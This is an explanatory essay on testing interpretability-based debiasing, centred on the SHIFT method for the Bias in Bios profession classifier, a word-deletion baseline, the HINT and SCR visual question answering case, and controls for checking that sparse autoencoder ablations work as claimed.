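# Testing whether a debiasing method beats simple baselines, separately from whether its mechanism works

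## Debiasing a classifier, and the two questions a test can answer

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or short biographies into professions. It learns from labelled examples and picks up on anything in them that predicts the label. Some of those predictors are accidents of how people gathered the data, and others reflect patterns that nobody wants the classifier to act on. A *spurious correlation* is a link between one of these unwanted predictors and the label that holds in the training data but should not drive the prediction. Debiasing means stopping the classifier from relying on that link.

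*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical case. The task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and in the training data, words such as "never" appear mostly in the contradictory pairs. A classifier can score well by looking for negations, but it then does badly on contradictions that contain none.

Several debiasing methods come from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. These methods find the internal features through which a classifier picks up the unwanted signal, and remove them. One can test whether the removal works as its designers intended and, separately, whether the method does better than a simple baseline.

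### Bias in Bios

For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the twenty-eight most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). The opening sentence gives the profession label, and the pronouns give a gender label, which is therefore binary. The classifier must predict the profession from everything after the first sentence. In one made-up example, the remaining text mentions a degree from Lehigh University and experience in weight loss surgery, patient support and diabetes. A human reader infers "nurse" from the patient support, but a classifier can also infer it, less reliably, from the word "she".

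Classifiers trained on these biographies use gender to predict occupation. One that recorded only which words occur in a text recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues then "scrubbed" the text by deleting first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps between men and women shrank and overall accuracy stayed roughly the same, but for some occupations a large gap remained. The scrubbed biographies also still contained clues to gender, such as the words "husband" and "mother". A second classifier, trained to predict gender from the scrubbed text, was right 65.5% to 68.2% of the time depending on its design, compared with 50% for guessing.

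In the full dataset, gender and profession are only partly correlated. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built a harder version from two professions. The *biased set* (the paper's "ambiguous set") contains only male professors and female nurses. The *balanced set* contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The task is to train on the biased set and do well on the balanced one.

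In the biased set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the labels don't determine whether the classifier should learn profession or gender. A classifier that learned only gender would be right every time on the biased set. On the balanced set, it would be right about male professors and female nurses but wrong about the other two groups, for a score of 50%. The classifier that Marks and colleagues trained in the ordinary way came fairly close to this. On the balanced set, its outputs agreed with the profession labels 61.9% of the time and with the gender labels 87.4% of the time, so it was mostly detecting gender rather than profession.

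Most debiasing methods need some labelled examples in which the two signals conflict, such as a few male nurses. Marks and colleagues deliberately withheld these examples because they may not be available in some real tasks. For instance, the examples for each category may come from a different source, so the source always identifies the category.

### What there is to remove

The classifier uses Pythia-70M, a small language model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained on the activations instead of the raw text. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and predicts "nurse" if the total passes a threshold. In the Bias in Bios experiment, the probe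 takes as input the activations at layer 4, averaged over all the tokens in the biography.

If a probe can predict gender from a language model's activations, the activations contain information about gender, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a model can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. To find out whether information affects the output, one has to intervene on it.

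Intervening requires a unit to intervene on, and single numbers make poor units, because one number (a "neuron") tends to respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, offers a different set of units. It is a second network, trained to rewrite a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set:

x = f₁(x)·v₁ + f₂(x)·v₂ + … + b + ε(x)

Each *v* is a fixed direction, each *f(x)* measures how strongly that direction is present in this input, *b* is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part of *x* that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises the error and the total size of the coefficients *f(x)*, and the second penalty drives most of them to zero. Marks and colleagues gave their SAEs 64 times as many directions as *x* has numbers, and the error term accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

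Each learned direction is called a *latent*. Ideally a latent stands for one recognisable concept, and some seem to. Marks and colleagues, for example, found latents that promote female-associated language in biographies of women. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of an SAE at or near random values and trained the rest. These partly random SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on standard measures: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for precise editing of the model's knowledge. A latent with a plausible label might therefore still be a poor guide to what the network computes, so an experimenter should check what happens when it is removed.

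*Ablation* is the removal. The experimenter sets a latent's coefficient to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that later computation cannot use it. The same can be done to a neuron, or to any direction *w* in the activations, by subtracting from *x* the part that lies along *w*:

x′ = x − (x·w / ‖w‖²) w

If a model's behaviour changes after part of it is removed, that part mattered. Unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the part didn't matter, since the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. SHIFT, which Marks and colleagues tested on Bias in Bios, debiases a classifier by ablating the latents that a human judges irrelevant to the task.

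### Scores and reference points

*Average accuracy* is the share of correct answers across all groups, where a group is one combination of label and unwanted signal, such as male nurses. It depends on how much weight each group gets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights each group by its size in the training data, which is a common choice. That rule would give male nurses and female professors no weight in the biased set, so a classifier that only detects gender would score 100%. The balanced set avoids this problem because all four groups are the same size.

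*Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. It can be far below the average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs in which blond men were rare, and it reached 94.8% on average but 41.1% on its worst group. The biased professor-and-nurse classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

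A score needs a point of comparison. A *baseline* is an alternative method that the new one must beat to be worth using. On Bias in Bios, the obvious baseline is *word deletion*, which removes the gendered words from the training text and then trains as usual. The comparison is only fair if the baseline gets the same inputs as the method. A *skyline* is a reference result from a procedure that has information the tested method lacks. Marks and colleagues built one by using the balanced set, which SHIFT never sees, to find the latents that contributed most to detecting gender, and then ablating them. Another skyline, the *oracle*, is a classifier trained directly on the balanced set with correct profession labels. It reached 93.0% on average and 91.9% on its worst group, so the ordinary classifier had a lot of room to improve.

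### Working as intended, and working better

In 2025 the forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reported that word deletion does about as well as SHIFT on this task. Samuel Marks, the first author of the SHIFT paper, agreed in a comment and distinguished two questions that trying a method on a practical task can answer. The first is whether the method works as intended. SHIFT did, though the ablations could have left enough gender information for the classifier to learn the same thing as before. The second is whether the method outperforms other techniques, which SHIFT did not do on this task.

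A *mechanism test* checks whether the intervention changes the model in the way claimed and whether that change produces the result. A *comparison test* checks whether the method beats simpler alternatives given the same inputs. A method can pass or fail each test, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Beats the baseline | Ties with the baseline or loses to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism works | The method achieves something on this task that the cheap alternative does not, and for the stated reason. | The account of the model's workings is accurate enough to act on. There is no reason yet to prefer the method on this task. |
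| Mechanism does not work | The procedure helps on this task. The explanation is wrong, so it is no guide to where else the procedure will help. | No claim in the method's favour on this task. A better implementation of the same idea might still succeed. |

SHIFT on Bias in Bios belongs at the top right. The bottom left is the easiest to miss, because a method there looks successful and researchers seldom look for a second explanation of a good result.

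*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) gives an example from visual question answering (VQA), in which a model must answer a question about an image. Models often ignore the image and give whatever answer was most common for that type of question in training. To expose this, researchers built a dataset, VQA-CP, in which the common answers differ between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, were meant to correct the problem by training the model to attend to the parts of the image that humans had marked as relevant. Both raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

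Shrestha and colleagues trained the same methods again with the human markings inverted, so that they pointed to irrelevant regions, and then with random markings. Accuracy still improved by about as much. HINT scored 48.2% with the real markings, 48.0% with inverted ones and 48.1% with random ones, while the network without either method scored 40.1%. The differences among the three versions were not statistically significant. Accuracy on the training data dropped, in HINT's case from 84.0% to 73.9%. They thought both methods disturbed training enough to make the network forget the common answers, which helps when the common answers are different in the test data. To check this, they wrote a deliberately crude penalty that pushes the network towards a score of zero for every possible answer. The penalty needs no human markings, and the network trained with it scored 48.9%.

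With human markings, HINT and SCR were somewhat better at finding the relevant regions than with inverted or random ones, though even then only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's rested on a properly relevant region. The human markings therefore moved the models slightly in the intended direction, but this shift did not cause the higher scores. A check on only the first part of the mechanism could have missed this.

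The figures for HINT also show why neither test can stand in for the other. Write *A* for accuracy on the test data. The gain over doing nothing is

A(method) − A(nothing) = 48.2 − 40.1 = 8.1 points.

For the mechanism, the relevant difference is between the method and a sham version of it, with the supposedly active ingredient scrambled:

A(method) − A(sham) = 48.2 − 48.1 = 0.1 points.

For the comparison, it is between the method and the cheap alternative:

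A(method) − A(baseline) = 48.2 − 48.9 = −0.7 points.

The sham score depends on what else the procedure does to the network besides what its designers intended, while the baseline score depends on how easily an unrelated procedure can solve the task. A method can therefore do well on one comparison and badly on the other. SHIFT could remove exactly the gender latents and owe its whole improvement to their removal, yet only match a script that deletes "she" and "he", because the script removes the same signal earlier and for less money. A method could also beat every rival tried so far while its sham version beat them by just as much.

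Marks takes a slightly more hopeful view of comparison tests in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, a March 2025 post. He argues that if an insight about a network lets someone outperform the baselines on a practical task, the insight is less likely to be an illusion, since an illusory one should fail in use. This seems right as a claim about likelihood, but HINT and SCR show that the test depends heavily on the choice of baselines. Both methods easily beat the network they started from, even though the insight behind them was mostly an illusion. Marks also says that a method must beat the best existing baseline, whether or not its designers know of it. By that standard, HINT would have lost to the crude penalty, and SCR, at 49.1%, would have beaten the penalty by 0.2 points.

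## The main case: SHIFT and the deletion of gendered words

Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT (Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for cases like the biased set, where the labels don't determine which signal the classifier should use. A person inspects what the classifier relies on and decides which parts are relevant to the task.

### The procedure

SHIFT starts with the ordinary probe, trained on the biased set, and SAEs for many places in Pythia-70M. One SAE covers the embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, and others cover the components of each layer. Each SAE has 32,768 latents, too many to read, so the first step is to find the few that matter to this classifier.

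Write C(y|x) for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label *y* of a biography *x*, and let m(x) = −log C(y|x). This is the classifier's loss, which grows as the classifier becomes less sure of the right answer. The importance of a latent with coefficient *a* is the change in loss when *a* becomes zero:

effect(a; x) = m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

Suppose the classifier gives a female nurse's biography a 90% chance of being a nurse's, and only 60% once a latent for "she" is zero. The loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51, so the latent's effect is about 0.4. To compute this exactly, one would have to run the model again for every latent. Marks and colleagues instead estimate it from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as *a* changes, which one can compute for many latents at once. The simplest estimate is −a · ∂m/∂a. It treats the loss as a straight line between *a*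 and zero, and it understates the true effect in some of the earliest parts of the network. They therefore average the gradient over ten evenly spaced points between zero and *a*:

effect(a; x) ≈ −a · (1/10) · Σ ∂m/∂a

They add up each latent's effects over all the tokens in a biography, average over biographies, and keep the latents whose average effect passes a threshold. For the Pythia classifier, 67 latents passed.

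This calculation uses only the biased set, so it cannot separate gender from profession. Zeroing a latent for "she" or one for "nurse" makes the classifier worse on those biographies. Marks and colleagues therefore separated the two by hand. For each of the 67 latents, they looked at the passages of general text on which it responded most strongly and the words it made the language model more likely to produce. One latent responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née", so they marked it as irrelevant to the task. Another responded to "RN" and "nurse", and they kept it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.

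Inspection is only possible if a person can understand the latents. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate how understandable latents and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The thirty most influential latents in the biography task averaged 81.5, and the thirty most influential neurons averaged 36.0. Marks and colleagues had planned to run SHIFT on neurons as a comparison, but gave up because they understood almost none of the neurons.

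The third step sets the 55 latents to zero and leaves the probe unchanged. The optional fourth step retrains the probe on the biased set, using activations from the language model with those latents ablated. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout. Retraining looks risky because a probe can still fit the labels in the biased set by detecting gender. It can help only if the ablations have removed enough information about gender that profession is now easier to learn.

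### Results on the balanced set

The first three numeric columns below are the accuracies Marks and colleagues report for Pythia-70M. "Gender" is the share of outputs that agree with the gender label, so 50% is ideal. CBP is the paper's baseline, described below.

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. The classifier's output matches both the profession and gender labels or neither for a female nurse or a male professor, and exactly one of them for a male nurse or a female professor. Since all four groups are the same size, the average accuracy is profession + gender − 50 on people who fit the pattern in the training data, and profession − gender + 50 on people who don't.

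| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group | People who fit the pattern | People who break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| CBP | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 93.4 | 73.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |

The original probe was almost perfect on male professors and female nurses and wrong about three quarters of the time on female professors and male nurses. Ablating the 55 latents lowered accuracy by about 7 points on the first group and raised it by 60 on the second. Retraining improved accuracy on both. A gap of 4 points between the groups remained, so the probe was probably still using some information about gender. But SHIFT's average accuracy now matched that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

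Retraining mattered much more on Gemma-2-2B, a larger language model. There, 46 latents passed the threshold, and Marks and colleagues judged 43 of them irrelevant. Ablation alone raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.0% and worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%. With retraining, accuracy reached 95.0% and worst-group accuracy 92.9%, close to the oracle's 95.0% and 93.1%. Marks and colleagues conclude that on Gemma the ablations also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions, and that retraining repaired the damage without bringing the bias back.

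### The paper's own baseline

The paper did compare SHIFT with another debiasing method, *concept bottleneck probing* (CBP), which Marks and colleagues adapted from earlier work on medical images. CBP limits what the probe can see. They wrote down twenty keywords, ten medical ones such as "hospital" and "triage" and ten academic ones such as "tenure" and "sabbatical". They ran each keyword through Pythia-70M, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average over all twenty. This gave one direction *cᵢ* per keyword. For a biography with average activations *x*, they computed its similarity to each direction,

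zᵢ = cos(x, cᵢ),

and trained a probe on those twenty numbers alone. None of the keywords mentions gender, so in principle the probe has to rely on profession.

CBP removed less of the bias than SHIFT. CBP's accuracy was 20 points lower on people who broke the pattern than on people who fitted it. A likely reason is that Pythia-70M learned the word "nurse" from text in which most nurses are women, so a biography of a woman looks slightly more similar to "nurse" whatever her job is.

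CBP takes little work. It needs no SAEs or inspection of latents, only twenty words that someone has to think of. Marks and colleagues also tuned it, trying different ways of normalising the directions and keeping the one that performed best. But it is still a fairly elaborate method that works on the model's activations, and the paper included no baseline that simply edits the text. That option was well known, since De-Arteaga and colleagues had tried it when they introduced the dataset five years earlier.

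SHIFT's lead over CBP also seems to depend on the language model. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B and compared the results with those for Pythia-70M. SHIFT with retraining beat CBP in worst-group accuracy by 21.3 points on Pythia-70M and by 5.6 on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-2-9B, its worst-group accuracy was 1.2 points lower than CBP's (90.3% against 91.5%), though its average accuracy was still higher (96.0% against 94.7%). A reader who saw only the Pythia results would therefore overestimate SHIFT's advantage over CBP. Perhaps larger models keep the meaning of "nurse" more separate from the gender of nurses, which would make CBP's twenty keywords a better filter.

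Yin and colleagues proposed a faster way to pick out the latents, using a sparse linear regression instead of the gradient calculation. With retraining, it took 125 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, and its worst-group accuracy of 91.5% matched CBP's. Like the original comparison, theirs has no word-deletion baseline. The test has also become a standard way to evaluate SAEs, and *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of such evaluations, includes an automated version.

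### Deleting the words

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* tested the missing baseline in three forms. Each removed pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered honorifics from the biographies and trained a linear probe on the biased set, again averaging the activations over all tokens.

| Activations used by the probe | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
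| Pythia-70M, layer 1 | 93.7 | 89.2 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 (the layer SHIFT used) | 86.5 | not reported |
| Embeddings of a different model | 92.7 | not reported |

At layer 1, word deletion came out 0.6 points above SHIFT with retraining on average and 0.2 points above it on the worst group.

The result on embeddings suggests why such a crude method can do so well. An embedding depends only on the token itself and not on its neighbours. If E(t) is the embedding of token *t* and a biography has *T* tokens, a linear probe with weights *w* computes

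w · (1/T) Σ E(t) = (1/T) Σ w·E(t).

Each token therefore adds a fixed score wherever it appears, and the classifier averages the scores. Word order makes no difference, and deleting "she" removes exactly what "she" contributed. Such a probe can get above 92% only if individual words are enough to identify the profession.

In this dataset, the profession the classifier has to learn and the gender it has to ignore are both largely conveyed by vocabulary. The post reproduces two biographies without their first sentences, which state the profession, but the remaining text still names it. The nurse's biography lists her jobs as staff nurse and nurse manager, and the professor's mentions two posts as assistant professor.

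Marks and colleagues give similar evidence in the appendix to the SHIFT paper, where they note that many of the latents they found simply detect gendered pronouns or names. Ablating a latent that responds to "she" removes much the same information as deleting the word. The post also reports that ablating only the latents at the embeddings gives much of SHIFT's benefit, which is evidence about both the mechanism and the baseline.

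### Is the match a fair one?

The deletion experiment deserves as much scrutiny as SHIFT, although people tend to examine a new method more closely than a baseline that makes it look bad. The experiment's weakest point is the choice of layer.

Marks and colleagues chose layer 4 for Pythia because the ordinary probe did best there on held-out examples from the biased set. They ruled out tuning SHIFT on the balanced set, since the problem assumes that nobody has such data. On Gemma, many layers did equally well on the biased set, so they made an exception and used the balanced set to find the layer where the ordinary probe generalised worst, which left the most room for improvement. This did not tune SHIFT itself, but it made the "before" figure as bad as possible.

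The post gives no reason for using layer 1. If its author tried several layers and kept the one with the best score on the balanced set, word deletion had an advantage that SHIFT did not. The right comparison is SHIFT with retraining, which scored 93.1%, because the deletion probe is also trained after the gender signal is removed. Deletion scored 0.6 points higher than this at layer 1, but at layer 4 it scored 86.5%, which is 6.6 points lower.

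A simple and fair way to choose the layer would be to delete the words, train a probe at each layer on the biased set, and pick the layer with the best accuracy on held-out biased biographies with the same words deleted. This applies the rule that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia to the edited text, and it needs no balanced data. If layer 1 had the best accuracy, the objection would no longer apply. Running SHIFT with a probe at layer 1 would also be useful, since SHIFT might improve there too.

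There are no layer 1 reference results for the ordinary biased probe or the oracle. Without the biased probe's result, we can't tell how much of the 93.7% comes from deleting words, because a probe at an earlier layer might be less biased to begin with. This doesn't affect the comparison with SHIFT's final score.

The baseline could probably have been stronger in another way too. De-Arteaga and colleagues also deleted first names, which the post does not list among the words its author removed. After the deletion, the nurse's biography would still contain "Alison" and "mother", while nothing in the professor's, which calls him "Dr." throughout, would reveal his gender. A probe trained on biographies like these could still learn to associate female names with nursing. By layer 4, the language model may have spread such clues across the activations of many tokens, which might explain the lower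 score there. A longer word list could narrow the gap, although De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it would not be feasible to delete every word that correlates with gender.

It is also unclear whether the author deleted the words from the test biographies as well as the training ones. The post describes removing them from "the Bias in Bios dataset", which suggests both, but its account of the embedding experiment mentions the deletion only for the training data. This matters because a classifier trained without "she" can still respond to it in a test. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this with a neural network that learns how much weight to give each word. When they trained it on scrubbed biographies and tested it on unscrubbed ones, it gave "she" much more weight than a network trained on the full text did. They attribute this to word embeddings, which give related words similar representations,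 so a network that has learned to use "mother" or "husband" has indirectly learned something about "she".

If the gendered words were still in the test biographies, deletion reached 93.7% under harder conditions than necessary. The comparison is still fair if they were removed, because SHIFT ablates its latents during the test too, and anyone using word deletion in practice would run the same script on every new biography. The post should say which was done, mainly so that others can repeat the experiment.

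Small differences between the scores mean little. In the embedding experiment, the probe trained on edited biased data scored 92.7%, while the oracle scored 89%. The author notes that this result came from one random seed. If an oracle can lose by 3.7 points, a lead of 0.6 points at layer 1 cannot show that deletion is better than SHIFT. We can conclude at most that the two are about equal.

### What each method has to know

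A comparison is also unfair if one side starts with knowledge that the other has to discover. Word deletion requires someone to know beforehand that gender is the problem and which words express it. CBP requires someone to know the vocabulary of the professions. SHIFT requires someone to understand the task well enough to recognise an irrelevant latent, but they don't need to know beforehand what the unwanted signal is.

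That is an advantage for SHIFT in principle, and Marks mentions it in his comment on the post. It played little part in this experiment, because Marks and colleagues built the biased set around gender and so knew what they were looking for when they opened the first latent. With that knowledge, they could easily have written a list of pronouns.

The inspection step also uses information from outside the biased set. Marks and colleagues interpreted the latents using a large collection of general text, which they point out is unlabelled, and they used no additional biographies. But general text mentions male nurses and female professors, and seeing a latent respond in such passages can help a reader tell whether it tracks gender or the job. Word deletion also uses outside knowledge, since it relies on what any English speaker knows about "he" and "she", and like the inspection step it needs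 no labelled examples of male nurses.

The methods differ much more in the work they require. Deleting a dozen or so words takes a few lines of code. For SHIFT, Marks and colleagues trained each of their Pythia SAEs on about two billion tokens, although others can reuse those SAEs. Yin and colleagues timed SHIFT with retraining at 356 seconds on Pythia-70M, not counting the time a person needs to read and judge the latents.

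### What the two sides concluded

The post's author concludes from this result that Bias in Bios, like any comparably simple dataset, is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. SAEs would have passed even if they could only pick out particular words. Showing that SHIFT is useful would require a task where it beats simpler methods, preferably by enough to justify the cost and complexity of training SAEs.

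The experiments in the post use Pythia-70M, except for the probe on another model's embeddings. Its author expects the criticism to apply to Gemma-2-2B too, because it concerns the dataset and not the model. That seems likely, since the biographies are the same, but the post has no deletion result for Gemma to compare with SHIFT's worst-group accuracy of 92.9%.

Marks accepted the main criticism, agreeing that one can match SHIFT's performance on this task given "the same affordances used by SHIFT". He did not raise the choice of layer, and whether the affordances were the same depends on how the author made that choice. He was still probably right to concede, because the layer 1 result, the embedding result and the large share of SHIFT's latents that detect pronouns and names all suggest that the gender signal here lies mostly in a few words. It would be surprising if carefully tuned word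 deletion fell far short of SHIFT.

Marks also rejected the defence that word deletion happened to work here but would obviously fail on other tasks, while there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail too. He called the claim about SHIFT "a bit shaky", because SHIFT may have worked on these biographies only because it amounted to deleting gendered words. If so, it could fail wherever deletion does. He thought only further experiments could settle the matter.

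## Checking that the mechanism does what is claimed

SHIFT's score on these biographies would look the same whether it only amounts to deleting gendered words, as Marks feared, or does something more general. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the ablation itself. The checks below apply to any method that removes something from a model, and each can catch a failure that the others miss.

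### Can a new classifier recover the signal?

A method may hide the unwanted signal from the measure its designers chose without removing it. The best-known example comes from word embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two methods for taking gender out of them. Both relied on the same definition of a word's gender bias, its position along the line between "she" and "he":

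bias(w) = w · (he − she)

One method edited finished embeddings to make this roughly zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. The other trained new embeddings that held most of the gender information in a single coordinate, which users could then drop. By the chosen measure, both greatly reduced the bias.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest bias in the original embeddings, half from each side, leaving out words such as "mother". They trained a new nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of these words to predict which side a word came from, and tested it on the other 4,000. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time on the first method's embeddings and 96.5% on the second's, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% without debiasing.

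The gender signal survived because neither method changed the distances between ordinary words very much. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can learn which neighbourhoods are female. The designers had measured success by the same quantity their methods were built to reduce, so a good score was almost guaranteed.

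SHIFT's gender score has a similar limitation. The score of 52.0% after retraining shows that the profession classifier makes little use of gender, but gender could still be present in the activations. Retraining partly tests whether gender can be recovered, because the new probe could have used gender to fit the biased set perfectly and mostly didn't. But it could also have used profession instead. A stricter test would be to train a new probe to predict gender from the ablated activations.

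That probe needs training data from all four groups. In the biased set the gender and profession labels are identical, so a "gender probe" trained there might only detect nurses. Using balanced data doesn't break SHIFT's rules, provided the experimenter uses it only to assess the result and not to improve it.

The type of probe also matters, because a linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one finds. Suppose a model stores gender in two numbers, each +1 or −1, which are equal for women and opposite for men, with all four combinations equally common. Neither number predicts gender alone, so an ordinary linear probe learns a weight of zero for both and can only guess. A probe that can multiply the numbers is right every time. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out that linear erasure methods offer guarantees only against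 linear probes, and that nonlinear probes can easily recover what was erased. They instead require the edited activations *Z* to be statistically independent of the attribute *C*, written I(C; Z) = 0, so that no probe could beat guessing. They prove that their method meets this standard under ideal conditions, but training on limited data may not reach those conditions, so they still test the results with nonlinear probes.

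How strict the probe should be depends on what uses the activations next. SHIFT's classifier is linear and takes its input from layer 4, so a linear probe at layer 4 covers everything the classifier could use. But after an ablation at the embeddings, several nonlinear layers process the result, and they could extract information that a linear probe placed right after the ablation misses.

The same test works on baselines. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran it on their scrubbed biographies and found that a classifier could still partly recover gender. Running the same gender probe after SHIFT and after word deletion would show which removes more gender information, even though the two methods tie on profession accuracy.

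### Would other latents do as well?

HINT and SCR raised accuracy regardless of which image regions they directed the model to. SHIFT would fail in the same way if ablating any 55 latents disturbed the classifier enough to raise its accuracy. Marks and colleagues tested this by ablating 55 random latents. They also built two skylines, which use the balanced set to choose what to ablate. None of the results below includes retraining.

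| | Pythia-70M: average | Pythia-70M: worst group | Gemma-2-2B: average | Gemma-2-2B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| Random latents | 61.8 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |

Ablating random latents had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because most latents are inactive most of the time. SHIFT on Pythia uses sixteen SAEs with a total of 524,288 latents, and the activity figures in the paper's appendix imply that only about 1,550 of these are active on a typical token. If the 55 random latents were drawn evenly from the full set, an average of 0.16 of them would be active on any given token, so ablating them would do almost nothing. A better control would use random latents that are active on biographies as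 often and as strongly as the chosen ones.

Another useful control would be to ablate every latent that passed the importance threshold, without human inspection. On Gemma, the inspection excluded only three of the 46 latents from ablation. If ablating all 46 and retraining gave a similar score, the inspection would have been unnecessary for this task.

The feature skyline ablates as many latents as SHIFT does, chosen from the same 67 on Pythia or 46 on Gemma by how much they contribute to detecting gender. On Pythia its average matches SHIFT's, and Marks and colleagues conclude that the human choices were optimal or nearly so. But any two selections of 55 from the same 67 latents share at least 43, so similar averages were likely anyway. On Gemma, the two selections can differ by at most three latents, yet the skyline scored 4.8 points higher on average and 6.7 higher on the worst group,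 so a few latents can evidently make a large difference.

On Pythia, SHIFT's worst group scored 13.1 points higher than the skyline's. This is possible because the skyline is not a true upper limit. The skyline ranks each latent only by its effect on gender detection and ignores how removing it affects profession recognition. A human who keeps a latent for "nurse" takes that effect into account.

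The neuron skyline ranks neurons in the same way, to test whether SAE latents are better units for this job. It did much worse, and on Gemma it made the classifier worse. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help to recognise professions. This result is good evidence for the latents, though ablating equal numbers of each favours them. In a separate experiment on grammar, about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Fifty-five neurons may therefore be too few, and one would have to try several numbers to find out.

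Another check is to use the same tool to remove the other signal. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated SHIFT by having a language model judge the latents. Their biased probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly detected profession instead of gender, which they attribute partly to training settings such as batch size, so they ablated latents for profession. With their best SAE, accuracy on profession fell from 86% to 65% and accuracy on gender rose from 64% to 83%. If the ablation had only damaged the classifier, both accuracies should have fallen.

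### Where does the effect arise?

An ablation can work through a simpler mechanism than its designers intended, and one way to look for this is to ablate the chosen latents in only part of the network. The write-up of the word-deletion experiment reports this test on Pythia, where 10 of SHIFT's 55 latents are at the embeddings and 45 are in later layers. Ablating only the 10 embedding latents gave an average accuracy of 85.6% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, compared with 84% and 58.5% for ablating only the 45 later ones.

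Karvonen and colleagues report a similar breakdown for the same task:

| Latents ablated | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| Embeddings only | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 only | 84% |
| Layers 3 and 4 only | 81% |
| Layer 4 only, using one TopK SAE | 90% |

The gains from removing the two sets of latents overlap heavily. From a baseline of 59%, removing the embedding latents adds 27 points and removing the later ones adds 25, but removing both adds only 29. We would expect this if the signal passes through both in turn. A latent for "she" at the embeddings feeds later latents that respond to women, so removing either set blocks most of the signal.

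An embedding latent can respond only to a token's identity, since no context has reached it yet. So the embedding result shows that removing information about individual words is enough for most of SHIFT's benefit here. It doesn't show that SHIFT can remove only such information, because the later latents alone achieve nearly as much on average. On Gemma, Marks and colleagues used no embedding latents, because the available embedding SAEs were experimental, and SHIFT with retraining still reached 95.0%.

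But even a latent in a later layer may respond only to the word "she", so the 84% is compatible with either account. Marks himself, commenting on the word-deletion result, took such figures as only very weak evidence that SHIFT would work more generally. A more direct test would delete the gendered words first and then ablate the later latents. At layer 4, deletion alone reached 86.5%, which leaves room for improvement. If the ablation raised that score and a matched random ablation didn't, the latents would have to carry something besides the deleted words.

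A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token. In the last row of the table, a single TopK SAE placed where the probe reads its input did slightly better than sixteen SAEs of the older kind spread through the network. Editing the probe's input was therefore enough for this task, and tracing how the model builds up its information about gender was unnecessary. Other methods, such as linear concept erasure, edit that input without an SAE.

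### Does the SAE have to learn anything?

The explanation for why SHIFT works assumes that the SAE has found directions the model really uses. But a large enough collection of arbitrary directions might also contain a few that happen to track gender, and SHIFT could work just by picking those out. Running SHIFT with an untrained SAE would test this.

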